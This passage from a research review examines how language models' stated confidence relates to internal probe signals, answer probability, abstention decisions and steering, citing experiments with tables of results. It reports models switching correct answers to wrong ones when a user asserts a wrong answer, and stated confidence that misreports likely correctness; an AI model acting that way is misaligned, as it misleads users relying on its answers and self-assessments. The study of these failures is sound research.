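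The accuracy probe might detect only that some kinds of question are hard, which requires no information about what the model knows. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) tested for this problem in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, using a similar probe that predicts whether ten sampled answers will disagree in meaning. They compared it with a classifier based only on which words the question contains. At the first layer where the probe worked, it failed to beat the word classifier in 12 of 24 combinations of model and question set, including 9 of the 11 that tested factual recall. Probes at deeper layers did better, but the study kept only combinations in which at least one layer beat the word classifier.

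Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, provide better evidence that the signal is specific to the model. They found a direction in a model's activations by taking the difference between the average for trivia questions it went on to answer correctly and the average for those it got wrong. On new trivia questions, this direction did slightly worse than a classifier that used only a numerical summary of the question's text, but it transferred better to questions about the locations of cities, the birth years of notable people and Olympic medals. It did not transfer to grade-school mathematics problems, so a direction learned from facts may not measure a general expectation of being right.

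### Why the reported cosines differ

The cosine between the weights of Miao and Ungar's two probes was below 0.04 at every layer. The paper also reports cosines of +0.26 and −0.63, but these compare the mean difference between high and low stated confidence with the mean difference between high and low accuracy, rather than comparing probe weights.

The cosine between two directions can depend heavily on whether they are probe weights or differences between group averages, as an invented example shows. Suppose one unit in a network records a person's height and another records their arm span, each with a variance of 1, and the two have a correlation of 0.8. A probe for height uses only the first unit, so its weights are (1, 0). A probe for arm span has weights (0, 1), and the cosine between the two probes is zero. But tall people also tend to have long arms, so the difference between the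 averages for tall and short people points along (1, 0.8), and the difference for arm span points along (0.8, 1). The cosine between these two vectors is 1.6/1.64, or 0.98.

More generally, if Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, two probes with weights w₁ and w₂ have scores with covariance

w₁ᵀ Σ w₂

When data are roughly bell-shaped and a probe with weights w reads a quantity perfectly, the difference in averages for that quantity points along Σw instead of w. Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Both the correlation of the scores and the cosine between group differences therefore depend on how the activations vary together, which the cosine between the weights leaves out. The cosine between the weights can also depend on the strength of the ridge penalty. Both probes use ridge regression, which penalises large weights. As the penalty grows, the weights turn towards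 the vector of the activations' covariances with the label, which is close to the difference in averages.

The +0.26 comes from layer 21 under the second prompt, where the model only rates its confidence. This suggests that the activations associated with high stated confidence are somewhat similar to those associated with high accuracy. The −0.63 comes from layer 15 under the third prompt, where the model rates its confidence and solves the problem in one pass. Miao and Ungar call the reversal the "Reasoning Contamination Effect" and suggest that activity associated with effort raises stated confidence on the hardest problems.

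However, with the third prompt, the model gives its rating before the solution, and the activations come from the end of the prompt, so no written reasoning could have affected them. The two prompts also end differently, the second with the word "Confidence:" and the third with instructions on how to format the answer. The reversal may come from this difference, or from the model preparing to write something else. A single strong axis could also produce it. For example, if longer problems received higher ratings but fewer correct answers, problem length could dominate both group differences and make them point in opposite directions.

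### What orthogonality proves

Hidden states in Qwen2.5-7B have 3,584 dimensions, so two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√3584, or 0.017, and a cosine below 0.04 is close to chance. Such a low cosine rules out strong alignment between the two probes' weights, but it does not show that the network specifically separates the two quantities. The probes also read activations from different prompts, and the same information could lie in different directions depending on the prompt.

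Probes for the same property can produce nearly orthogonal directions. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) fitted one direction for answer correctness on TruthfulQA, a test built around misconceptions, and another on HaluEval, a collection of invented and genuine answers. Each direction separated right from wrong answers well on its own dataset, but the absolute cosine between them was 0.08. If orthogonality proved that concepts were separate, correctness on TruthfulQA and correctness on HaluEval would also be different concepts.

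Orthogonal weights can give strongly correlated scores, as the example of height and arm span shows. Miao and Ungar address this with four analyses in an appendix. They reduced the activations to 200 dimensions and extracted ten directions for each quantity by repeatedly fitting a probe and removing its direction before fitting the next.

The first analysis measures the angles between the two sets of directions. The average angle was between 76.0° and 79.6°, depending on the layer, compared with 79.1° for random sets. The smallest angle at any layer was 56.8°, a little below the roughly 65° expected for random sets of this size. The analysis extends the cosine test to more directions but has the same weakness, because angles do not show whether scores are correlated.

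The second analysis addresses that weakness by using canonical correlation analysis, which finds the combination of accuracy directions and the combination of confidence directions whose scores correlate most strongly across questions. With five directions for each quantity, the correlation on test questions was between 0.23 and 0.36 at most layers and peaked at 0.40. Even the most closely related scores therefore shared no more than 16% of their variance. This makes the case of height and arm span unlikely here, although the scores are not independent.

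In the third analysis, removing all ten accuracy directions left the stated-confidence probe with 96–99% of its R². Removing the ten confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72–96%, depending on the layer. In the fourth analysis, predicting each quantity from the other's directions alone gave an R² of at most 0.056. This is compatible with the accuracy probe's larger loss, because a direction that predicts nothing by itself can still help a probe by cancelling noise.

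Together, the analyses largely resolve the objection about correlated scores, but only for part of the accuracy signal. The accuracy directions in the appendix explained at most about 0.3 of the variation in accuracy, while the main probe explained 0.55.

A less interesting explanation for the separation is also possible. If a model's ratings have little to do with its accuracy, good probes for the two will give nearly unrelated scores however the network is organised. In that case, the geometry mostly adds little to what the model's behaviour already shows. But the probes also show that the activations contain a fairly good estimate of accuracy that the ratings do not reflect.

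*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) interprets the result as a "readout failure", in which the information exists but does not reach the stated confidence. Showing that a model does not use its accuracy signal would require changing that signal and checking that the stated confidence stays the same. Miao and Ungar steer only along the stated-confidence direction, so they do not test this.

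### Steering the stated number

Miao and Ungar computed the steering vector using 11 versions of the second prompt. One is the plain prompt, and the other ten each add a note, usually to push the confidence rating up or down. One note tells the model to be extremely uncertain about its mathematical ability and to give most problems a confidence below 20. For each question, they subtracted the average activation for ratings below 25 from the average for ratings above 75, then averaged these differences over all questions.

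Comparing ratings of the same question removes the effect of its difficulty. The paper claims that this also controls for how the prompt is framed, but the framing differs between the high and low ratings. The vector may therefore represent an instruction to sound cautious or confident rather than whatever normally determines the rating.

Steering can greatly change a model's stated confidence. Adding the vector at three quarters of the typical activation length raised Mistral-7B's average rating on mathematics problems from 65% to 99%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 23%. A vector made from mathematics problems also worked on trivia, moving Llama's average from 24% up to 77% or down to 6%. For Qwen, the same transfer had a smaller effect, moving the average from 59% up to 64% or down to 53%. Vectors from base models also worked in the instruction-trained versions. Subtracting one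 in the instruction-trained Llama lowered its average rating from 88% to 11%, which suggests that later training had not removed the direction.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identifies a circuit (a small group of components that carries out a particular function) that inflates a model's stated confidence, and reports that intervening on it substantially improves calibration. This supports the view that part of a model's overconfidence arises when it produces its confidence number.

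### The two-stage repair

Miao and Ungar use both directions to correct the stated confidence. First, the accuracy probe uses the activations after a problem to predict how often the model will solve it. A second step, fitted on graded problems, then adjusts these predictions to match how often the model solved those problems.

In the second stage, the model rates its confidence in a separate run while being steered. To choose the steering strength, Miao and Ungar tried 41 values between −2 and 2 on validation problems and recorded the average rating at each. If the probe predicts 30% for a problem, the method uses the resulting curve to find and apply the strength that should produce an average rating of 30%.

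The table gives expected calibration error in percentage points on MATH, a set of competition problems. SteerConf is an earlier method that combines ratings from prompts ranging from cautious to confident.

| Model | Unsteered | SteerConf | Two-stage steering | Reduction from unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 46.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 times |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 | 24.3 | 3.3 | 10.6 times |
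| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 19.5 | 10.7 | 3.4 times |

The paper summarises this as a 4- to 7-fold reduction, but its figures range from 3.4 to 10.6. These figures also don't show how much of the gain comes from distinguishing easy problems from hard ones. The average unsteered ratings were about 45%, 65% and 66%. Subtracting the calibration errors gives roughly 30% for each, which was probably the models' accuracy. Lowering all of a model's ratings by the same amount would therefore have closed the gap between its average rating and its accuracy, but the paper does not test this correction or report AUROC.

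Ghosh and colleagues show why calibration error alone can mislead. On 842 questions, stated confidence had a lower calibration error than agreement among samples (0.037 compared with 0.070), mainly because the adjusted confidence ratings stayed close to the average accuracy. But agreement separated right from wrong answers about twice as well and had the better Brier score.

Miao and Ungar's other measures also improved. The average gap between a problem's rating and its empirical accuracy fell from 40 to 9 points for Mistral, and the correlation of 0.80 suggests that the probe distinguishes between problems. But the steered rating contains little information that the probe's prediction lacks, since the prediction determines the steering strength. A developer with access to the activations could show the prediction directly. Steering does put the estimate into the model's own text, but the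 paper does not compare the steered rating with the prediction, so there is no evidence that steering makes the estimate more accurate.

The repair requires a second run because steering the model while it solved the problem reduced its accuracy, and stronger steering reduced it more. Each rating in the evaluation was the average of 50 steered samples, so a single rating would be noisier than the ratings in the table. Fitting the probe takes another 50 marked answers for every training problem.

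### Correctness and output entropy

The accuracy probe estimates whether a model will answer correctly. Cho and colleagues instead test whether activations indicate that a particular answer is correct. They gave 11 models (124 million to 14 billion parameters) TruthfulQA questions paired with correct or incorrect answers and saved the activations at the last token. Linear probes separated the two kinds of answer with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.97.

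Cho and colleagues found that the signal needed few dimensions. They projected the activations onto the directions that varied most closely with the labels, and performance peaked with two to eight of these directions and was worse with 32. In this small space, comparing an answer's distance from the average correct answer with its distance from the average incorrect one worked about as well as a trained probe, so correct and incorrect answers differ mainly in their average position.

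The study then compared the probes with measures based on the models' output, including semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. In four models tested on TruthfulQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.60 and token entropy had 0.51 to 0.52, while the probes had 0.80 to 0.94. Average semantic entropy was 0.06 for correct answers and 0.12 for incorrect ones, so the models were usually consistent even when they were wrong. Probes trained to predict semantic entropy also failed to separate correct from incorrect answers.

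This is the same pattern as in the brain myth example, but on a larger scale. The internal signal's advantage largely disappears on ordinary questions, as the AUROCs for Qwen2-7B show.

| Method | TruthfulQA | SciQ (science) | FEVER (fact-checking) | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the two averages | 0.929 | 0.967 | 0.963 | 0.914 |
| P(True) | 0.477 | 0.952 | 0.931 | 0.925 |

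The comparison on TruthfulQA gives the internal method an advantage because it was trained on labelled answers from the same dataset, while P(True) used no labelled answers. In another test in the paper, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.64 with the same model and dataset, so the size of the gap also depends on the set-up.

A probe trained on marked misconceptions could learn what they have in common, such as sounding like folklore, so its ability to identify them does not show that the model represents them as false. Consistent with this, probes trained only on TruthfulQA transferred poorly, with an average AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66 on the other three datasets. Training on several datasets at once raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five models in that test with at least a billion parameters, so there is some common signal, but a probe needs varied examples to find it.

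Steering Qwen2-7B along the correctness direction modestly reduced its errors on TruthfulQA. Its error rate fell from 61% at the strongest negative setting to 52% at the strongest positive setting, while steering along random directions hardly changed it. These figures are approximate because the answers were marked by a word-matching rule.

### Evidence from larger models

Miao and Ungar tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and say that the geometry may differ in larger ones. No published work seems to have repeated their comparison of probe weights at a larger scale. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found evidence that models with up to 70 billion parameters contain an estimate of their own accuracy, and the signal was strongest in the largest, Llama 3.3 70B. The direction they found also predicted correct answers better than the models' stated confidence did. But they did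 not look for a stated-confidence direction, so their results don't show whether the two directions are orthogonal.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) studied Google's Gemma 3 27B on trivia. The model answered, rated its confidence, and later judged whether its answer was correct. The stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.74, about the same as answer probability. A perfect probe for these ratings would therefore also partly predict accuracy, so the signals for stated confidence and accuracy can't be independent in this model.

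The activations still contained information that the ratings did not. A probe on the line break after the answer predicted the model's later verdict on that answer with an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.908 for stated confidence, answer probability and actual correctness combined. Among wrong answers, the figures were 0.958 and 0.715. However, the verdict itself is often mistaken. Gemma accepted 68% of its own wrong answers.

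Part of the disagreement with Miao and Ungar may come from when the model is asked to state its confidence. An earlier study by the same group, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), suggests that stated confidence reflects an evaluation of how well an answer fits its question. The model stores the result just after the answer and retrieves it when asked for a rating. With Miao and Ungar's second prompt, the model is asked for a rating when no answer exists, so that rating may measure something else.

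*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also found partial separation between stated confidence and answer probability in a multiple-choice test. Activations just before the answer predicted stated confidence with an R² of 0.39 and calibrated answer probability with an R² of 0.58. Of the 0.39 for stated confidence, 0.27 remained after accounting for the calibrated probability. The same activations predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, whereas Miao and Ungar report a good internal estimate.

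The confidence a model states also depends on how it is asked. Ghosh and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters for a number from 0 to 100 and, separately, for one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea". The correlation between the two was only 0.126, but about 87% of the numbers were 90 or higher, which left little variation to compare. A direction fitted to one format may therefore not represent stated confidence in another. Nobody yet knows whether stated confidence has a single direction, which any claim that it is orthogonal to another direction assumes.

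### Words such as "probably"

Models also express confidence in words. A word like "probably" can be useful even if a model uses it differently from people. It could mean 60% or 90%, as long as the model uses it consistently and a reader can learn what it means.

Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested whether expressions such as "probably" reliably indicate how often a model is right. They used seven models, including GPT-4o, and seven datasets. They measured how often answers containing each expression were correct, then used that accuracy as the expression's confidence level on new questions. The average calibration error was 8% on questions from the same dataset and 18% on other datasets, compared with 17% when the models were asked to state their confidence as a number. The accuracy of answers containing an expression tended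 to rise and fall with the model's accuracy on the whole dataset. A model that is right 80% of the time when it says "probably" on easy questions may therefore be right much less often when it says "probably" on hard ones. The ranking of expressions by accuracy also varied between datasets, with an average rank correlation of 0.21.

Correctness may be too strict a standard, since a model can express its own confidence faithfully and still be wrong. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) instead uses agreement among samples, measured as how often further answers to the same question did not contradict a sentence and averaged for each uncertainty marker. The 13 models tested included larger commercial systems such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

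The meanings of the expressions still shifted between tasks. For GPT-5, the average error in predicting agreement from an expression was 0.11 within a dataset and 0.26 across datasets. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more consistent, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12. Within each dataset, different expressions had similar average agreement, so the choice of expression conveyed little.

When the list of expressions included the absence of any hedge, their order was much more stable than in the earlier study, with rank correlations of 0.68 or more for most models. Without that entry, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it hardly changed for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. For many models, then, the presence or absence of a hedge is a more dependable sign of confidence than the choice of hedge.

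## Confidence as willingness to stand by an answer

A model's stated confidence is often a poor guide to whether its answer is right. Kumaran proposes that it reflects commitment, the model's readiness to stand by an answer, more than correctness. If so, a rating of 90% is better evidence that the model will stick with its answer than that the answer is true.

### The two-stage experiment

The design comes from research on rodents. An animal smells a mixture of two odours and goes left or right depending on which is stronger. It then either waits for a delayed reward or leaves to start a new trial. Researchers treat waiting as a sign of confidence. A language model can also rate its own confidence, so Kumaran could compare the rating with the later choice.

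In the first stage, the model answers a question. In a separate call, it then sees the question and its answer and rates how likely the answer is to be correct, using either one of ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", or a number from 0 to 100. Neither prompt mentions abstaining. In the second stage, the model again sees the question and its answer, but not its rating, and chooses between sending the answer to a user and abstaining. The prompt warns that some questions have no correct option and advises caution.

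Kumaran tested four models that answered without reasoning first: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B. They answered factual questions with four options (SimpleQA) and harder science questions with ten (MMLU-Pro). Kumaran recorded the probability of the chosen option and calibrated it by adjusting the temperature on separate questions. Abstention rates ranged from 6% to 83%. Every model abstained more often on its wrong answers than on its right ones, with a difference of 3 to 22 percentage points.

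The decision-truth gap compares how well a signal predicts the two outcomes:

gap = AUROC for predicting abstention − AUROC for predicting correctness

For example, Gemma 4's class ratings on SimpleQA predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.796 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.533, a gap of 0.26. A positive gap means that the signal predicts abstention better than it predicts correctness.

| Model and questions | Stated confidence, classes | Stated confidence, numbers | Calibrated answer probability |
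|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, SimpleQA | +0.23 | +0.23 | +0.14 |
| Gemma 4, SimpleQA | +0.26 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | +0.12 | +0.24 | +0.10 |
| Qwen 3, SimpleQA | +0.10 | +0.25 | −0.06 |
| Gemma 3, MMLU-Pro | +0.12 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| Gemma 4, MMLU-Pro | +0.18 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | +0.14 | +0.20 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3, MMLU-Pro | +0.05 | +0.14 | −0.05 |

The gap ranged from +0.05 to +0.26 for class ratings and from −0.06 to +0.14 for answer probability. Gemma 4's numerical result on MMLU-Pro means little, because more than 98% of its ratings there were 100. Answer probability had no consistent gap, although Gemma 3 and GPT-4o had clear ones on SimpleQA. Answer probability predicted correctness better than either kind of rating in all eight combinations.

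Removing the warning from the cautious prompt cut GPT-4o's abstentions on SimpleQA from 72% to 35%, but the gap for class ratings was still larger than the gap for answer probability in every combination.

### Whether a threshold explains the gap

A gap can arise even when a rating contains only information about truth. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers a confidence of 90% and gets nine right, and gives ten others 50% and gets five right. It commits to every answer at 90% and abstains on the rest. Its confidence predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.74, because one wrong answer has a confidence of 90% and five right ones have 50%. The gap is 0.26, as large as any in the table.

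There is evidence that models abstain when their confidence falls below a threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* describes an experiment that added abstention as a fifth option to four-option questions. A model's confidence in an earlier run, without that option, predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or subject did, and steering the model towards higher confidence made it abstain less. Stated confidence also helped to predict abstention after accounting for answer probability, although it predicted correctness less well. Models might therefore apply the threshold to some mixture of signals.

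Kumaran tested whether stated confidence contains more than a noisy signal of truth, using answer probability as a stand-in for the evidence behind an answer. For each model and set of questions, he fitted a straight line that predicts stated confidence from answer probability. He then kept only the remainder, the distance of stated confidence above or below the line. If the line predicts 0.7 for an answer and stated confidence is 0.9, the remainder is +0.2.

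The part of the class ratings that answer probability did not explain predicted abstention in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median of 0.49. In the reverse procedure, the part of answer probability that the ratings did not explain predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63). Kumaran concludes that ratings contain a component related to commitment but not to truth.

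The size of this component varied. After the subtraction, Gemma 4's class ratings on SimpleQA kept about 90% of their above-chance power to predict abstention, but GPT-4o's kept only 17%. GPT-4o's numerical ratings kept 52%, so the result depends partly on how the prompt asks for confidence.

The test does not fully exclude the threshold explanation. Kumaran expects that if ratings are only truth plus noise, the remainder will be noise and predict neither abstention nor correctness. But the model may apply its threshold to the rating itself, noise included. Noise that lowers an answer's rating would then also make the model more likely to abstain, so the remainder would predict abstention but not correctness, as Kumaran found.

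His prediction requires the noise in the rating to be separate from whatever influences the decision. The model gives the rating and makes the decision in different calls, so chance variation in one would not affect the other. But an odd-looking name in the question might both lower the rating and make the model abstain, without affecting whether the answer is right. Whether to call such an influence shared noise or commitment is partly a matter of definition. Either way, the results suggest that something other than reliable evidence of truth affects both the rating and the decision.

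Answer probability is also an imperfect measure of evidence. It accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variation in class ratings, so subtracting it left most of that variation in place. Kumaran replies that if the remainder still contained much evidence of truth, it would predict correctness, and it did not. This is a good reply for reliable evidence, but a model can also misjudge evidence. A model that has learned the brain myth might, because of the myth, both rate "ten per cent" highly and stand by it. Its rating would track its decision and not the truth, but it would still be an estimate of correctness, though a mistaken one. Kumaran accepts that a subjective estimate of correctness can count as confidence without matching the facts.

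In several combinations, answers with a lower remainder were more often correct. Kumaran treats this reversal as further evidence against the threshold explanation, but the subtraction could have caused it. If ratings and answer probability share a component unrelated to truth, removing it means subtracting some multiple of answer probability. This also subtracts the part of answer probability that tracks truth, which leaves the remainder slightly lower for correct answers.

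### Models that reason before answering

Kumaran repeated the experiment with four reasoning models (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 in its thinking mode) on four sets of questions, including Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which is very difficult. The gap for stated confidence was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of +0.16. GPT-oss-120B's ratings on MMLU-Pro predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.96 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.77. The exception was Kimi K2 on HLE, which had a gap of −0.08 and gave nearly all its ratings close to the top of the scale.

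Kumaran also compared how much of the variation in ratings the decision and correctness each accounted for. The decision accounted for more in 13 of the 16 combinations according to the detailed results, although the main text gives 14.

The test of the threshold explanation is weaker for reasoning models. A reasoning model has usually settled on one option before it writes its final answer, so the probability of that option is nearly always close to 1. Kumaran therefore measured answer probability near the end of the reasoning or just after it, which was possible in only seven combinations. In four of them, stated confidence predicted correctness better than answer probability did, so answer probability was a poor proxy for evidence. Stated confidence kept a median of 87% of its power to predict abstention after accounting for correctness and answer probability, but because the proxy was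 poor, this adjustment may have removed little of the effect of evidence.

Reasoning models also had their written reasoning in context both when they rated their confidence and when they decided whether to abstain. A sentence such as "I'm not certain about this date" could have affected both responses, so some of the agreement between ratings and decisions may come from the shared text rather than from a lasting internal state.

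### Signals inside Gemma

Kumaran tested whether the two Gemma models' activations just after the answer, before the abstention prompt, predicted the later decision. In Gemma 4, a linear probe at this position predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while both kinds of rating combined with answer probability reached only about 0.82. A probe for correctness reached 0.66, far below the scores of truth probes on simple statements. In Gemma 3, the probes reached 0.95 for the decision and 0.64 for correctness.

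The decision probe for Gemma 4 reached only 0.68 at the end of the question, before the answer. Most of the information must therefore depend on the answer or the options, not just on the question's subject or difficulty.

A simple weighted sum of activations can recover the later decision, but it recovers correctness much less well. This is more informative than finding that the decision is predictable at all, which is unsurprising because Kumaran always took the most likely token. The decision therefore depended only on the question, the options, the answer and a fixed instruction, and the model had already read all of these except the instruction.

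The scores of Gemma 4's decision probe formed two clusters instead of a smooth range. The smaller cluster contained 15.7% of the answers, and the model later abstained on 15.3%, so the activations already nearly separate the answers the model will send from those it will withhold. The cosine between the decision and correctness probes was −0.01, but as with the probes Miao and Ungar compared, this does not mean the two signals are independent.

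A steering test gives causal evidence. Kumaran made a stated-confidence vector from the mean difference in Gemma 4's activations between answers with high and low stated confidence, and another vector for answer probability. The two had a cosine of 0.35 to 0.48 in the relevant layers, so he removed the part of the stated-confidence vector that pointed along the answer-probability vector. Pushing activations along the remaining direction towards low stated confidence, when Gemma 4 was about to choose whether to abstain, increased abstention. Pushing the other way reduced it by less, perhaps because the model abstained on few answers to begin with. Steering with the part of the answer-probability vector that did not overlap with stated confidence also changed abstention.

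A direction associated with Gemma 4's ratings can therefore influence its decision without overlapping with answer probability. Kumaran proposes that the rating and the decision both reflect a shared internal state; he does not claim that the rating causes the decision. He did not run the same test on Gemma 3 because its two vectors had a cosine of about 0.80, so little would have remained after removing the overlap.

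### Abstaining when errors are costly

If a model uses its confidence to decide whether to answer, it should abstain more often when the penalty for errors is higher. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this by stating the penalty in the prompt. A correct answer earned one point, abstaining earned none, and an error lost between 0.1 and 100 points. With a penalty of 10 points, a model should answer only if its confidence is above 10/11, or about 91%.

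The ten models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty, and their stated confidence hardly changed with it. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made little difference. On HLE with penalties of at least 10, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 51%, but its choices matched the threshold rule only 19% of the time.

These results limit the commitment hypothesis, because a rating of 51% from a model that answers nearly everything doesn't directly measure its willingness to answer. The hypothesis can still hold for rankings, if a model is more likely to withhold the answers it rates lowest. Kumaran's results also show a reluctance to abstain on HLE. Gemini 3 Flash answered only 32% of the questions correctly, but it abstained on only 18% even when warned to be careful.

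Wang and colleagues found that applying the threshold rule to each model's stated confidence would have improved its score, and they take this as evidence that models have useful information about their uncertainty but fail to act on it. The evidence is weak for HLE, because all ten models would still have scored below zero on average, whereas abstaining on every question would have scored zero. Much of the improvement may come from answering less often.

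### Four signals in one conversation

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, studied how a user's reply to an answer affects the model's confidence, whereas the experiments above included no reply. After the model answers a short factual question, the user asks again, agrees, or says that the answer is wrong. The reply may also supply an answer, either the right one or a plausible wrong one. This let Tran separate the effect of the user's attitude from the effect of the supplied answer.

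The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and 200 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. The model first got 119 right and 81 wrong.

| User's reply | Wrong answers that became right (of 81) | Right answers that became wrong (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
| Agrees | 2 | 8 |
| Says the answer is wrong | 12 | 71 |
| States the right answer | 57 | 10 |
| Says the answer is wrong and gives the right one | 65 | 15 |
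| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
| Says the answer is wrong and gives another wrong one | 0 | 30 |

The answer the user supplied affected the model's response much more than the user's attitude did. Stating the right answer led the model to correct about 70% of its errors, and stating a wrong one led it to change about 65% of its right answers to wrong ones. Because these rates are similar, the model's accepting a correction is weak evidence that it recognised the correction as true. When the user rejected the model's answer and gave the right one, at least 80% of the recorded changes from right to wrong were scoring errors.

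Tran measured four signals before and after the reply: stated confidence, answer probability, a probe's output, and P(True), which is the probability a model gives to its own answer being true. He calculated answer probability as the geometric mean of the token probabilities so that answers would not score lower for being longer. He fitted the probe to predict whether the first answer was correct, then kept its weights fixed for the rest of the conversation. The table shows the average changes.

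| User's reply | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Answer probability | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.03 | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agrees | −0.03 | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Rejects the answer and gives a wrong one | −0.15 | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Rejects the answer and gives the right one | +0.25 | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

When the user supplied the right answer, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points but stated confidence fell by 15. P(True) hardly changed on average, but it rose by 0.15 when a wrong answer became right and fell by 0.41 when the scorer recorded a change from right to wrong. When the user argued for a wrong answer and the model gave in, P(True) fell by 0.85.

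Stated confidence fell regardless of what the user wrote, which Tran attributes to the length of the conversation rather than to evidence. It fell on all six question sets with Qwen2.5-7B, but no other model family showed a consistent fall, and in Microsoft's Phi-4 it rose. The changes in the table therefore describe only Qwen2.5-7B, although the signals also disagreed in the four other models for which Tran repeated the comparison.

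The choice of signal also changed how well calibrated the model appeared. The next table covers 195 of the questions, before and after the user argued for a wrong answer.

| Signal | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Answer probability | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Probe, on questions not used to fit it | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
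| P(True) | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The user's pressure improved the calibration and discrimination of stated confidence but worsened both for answer probability, so studies that measured only one of them would reach opposite conclusions. The improvement in calibration is misleading, because average stated confidence remained more than 30 percentage points below accuracy. Different ways of asking a model to judge its answer can also produce different signals. P(True) is a self-assessment too, but before the reply it separated right from wrong answers far better than stated confidence did.

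### What the frozen probe follows

The probe learned to predict correctness, but on Qwen2.5-7B its output also rose for answers that stayed wrong. When the user simply asked again, the output rose by 0.38 on the 81 answers that stayed wrong. Tran concludes that the probe tracks the answer the model keeps rather than the truth.

These scores came from questions used to fit the probe. This favours the conclusion because the probe had learned to score those wrong answers near zero, so almost any change in the activations would raise their scores. Tran therefore refitted the probe and tested it on held-out questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rise was still 0.32, and no probe trained on randomly shuffled labels produced a rise that large. The result also held for Llama-3-8B, with a rise of 0.20 after Tran removed repeated text that the model had added to its answers.

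The result did not hold on held-out questions for the other four models. Scores fell for Mistral-7B and Phi-4, and the rise for Qwen2-7B was too small to distinguish from zero. For Qwen2.5-14B, the probe's score fell when the user asked again and rose when the user agreed. In an earlier count, scores rose in all 24 combinations of model and dataset, but that count covered only questions used for fitting.

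Even for Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score may contain information about truth. It rose when a wrong answer became right and fell when a right answer became wrong, as a truth signal would. The only conflicting result is that it also rose when a wrong answer stayed wrong, but a truth signal combined with a general increase after the second message could produce all three patterns. Tran did not steer the model, so the results do not show whether the signal affects the answer.

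### Errors that survive a second question

Tran then tried to correct the 81 persistent errors. Asking again up to the fifth turn corrected two, while neither a fresh chat nor an option to abstain corrected any. Supplying the right answer corrected between 75% and 95% of them, depending on the wording.

The test design makes these failures less striking. The message asking the model to answer again included the instruction "Do not change your answer unless you are sure you were wrong." With a shorter request that omitted this instruction, the model had corrected four errors at the second turn instead of none. The fresh chat contained only the original question, and Tran always took the model's most likely token, so the model would be expected to repeat its original error. Sampling several answers at random would have been a fairer test.

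An abstain option cannot correct a wrong answer, but it can keep the user from seeing it. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 94% of the persistent errors, although it also abstained on 62% of the answers that had stayed right. It would therefore repeat most of these errors if asked again but withhold them if allowed to abstain. This means a model can keep an answer under questioning without committing to it in Kumaran's sense.

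Tran repeated these tests in two preregistered studies on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-32B. No method that left an answer out of the message reached the 15% repair rate that Tran had set in advance as a threshold. In later, larger tests on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B, a reply that amounted to "I don't know" repaired about 12% of the errors, though the uncertainty range for Qwen2.5-32B included 15%.

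Supplying the right answer also worked in the replications, but the automatic scorer overstated the effect for Mistral. It counted any answer containing the right name as correct, even if the answer rejected that name. When another model graded the full answers, the repair rate from simply stating the right answer was 55% rather than 72%.

In practice, a system doesn't have the right answer to supply, so Tran also tried sentences retrieved from documents about each question. Across four models, sentences containing the right answer repaired 67% to 76% of errors, compared with 2% to 12% for sentences without it. The sentences without the answer also lowered accuracy on questions the models had previously answered correctly, from 100% to between 30% and 78%. The questions were short trivia, where a model can often correct its answer by copying a name, so results may differ on longer reasoning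 tasks.

### Treating the readouts as one quantity

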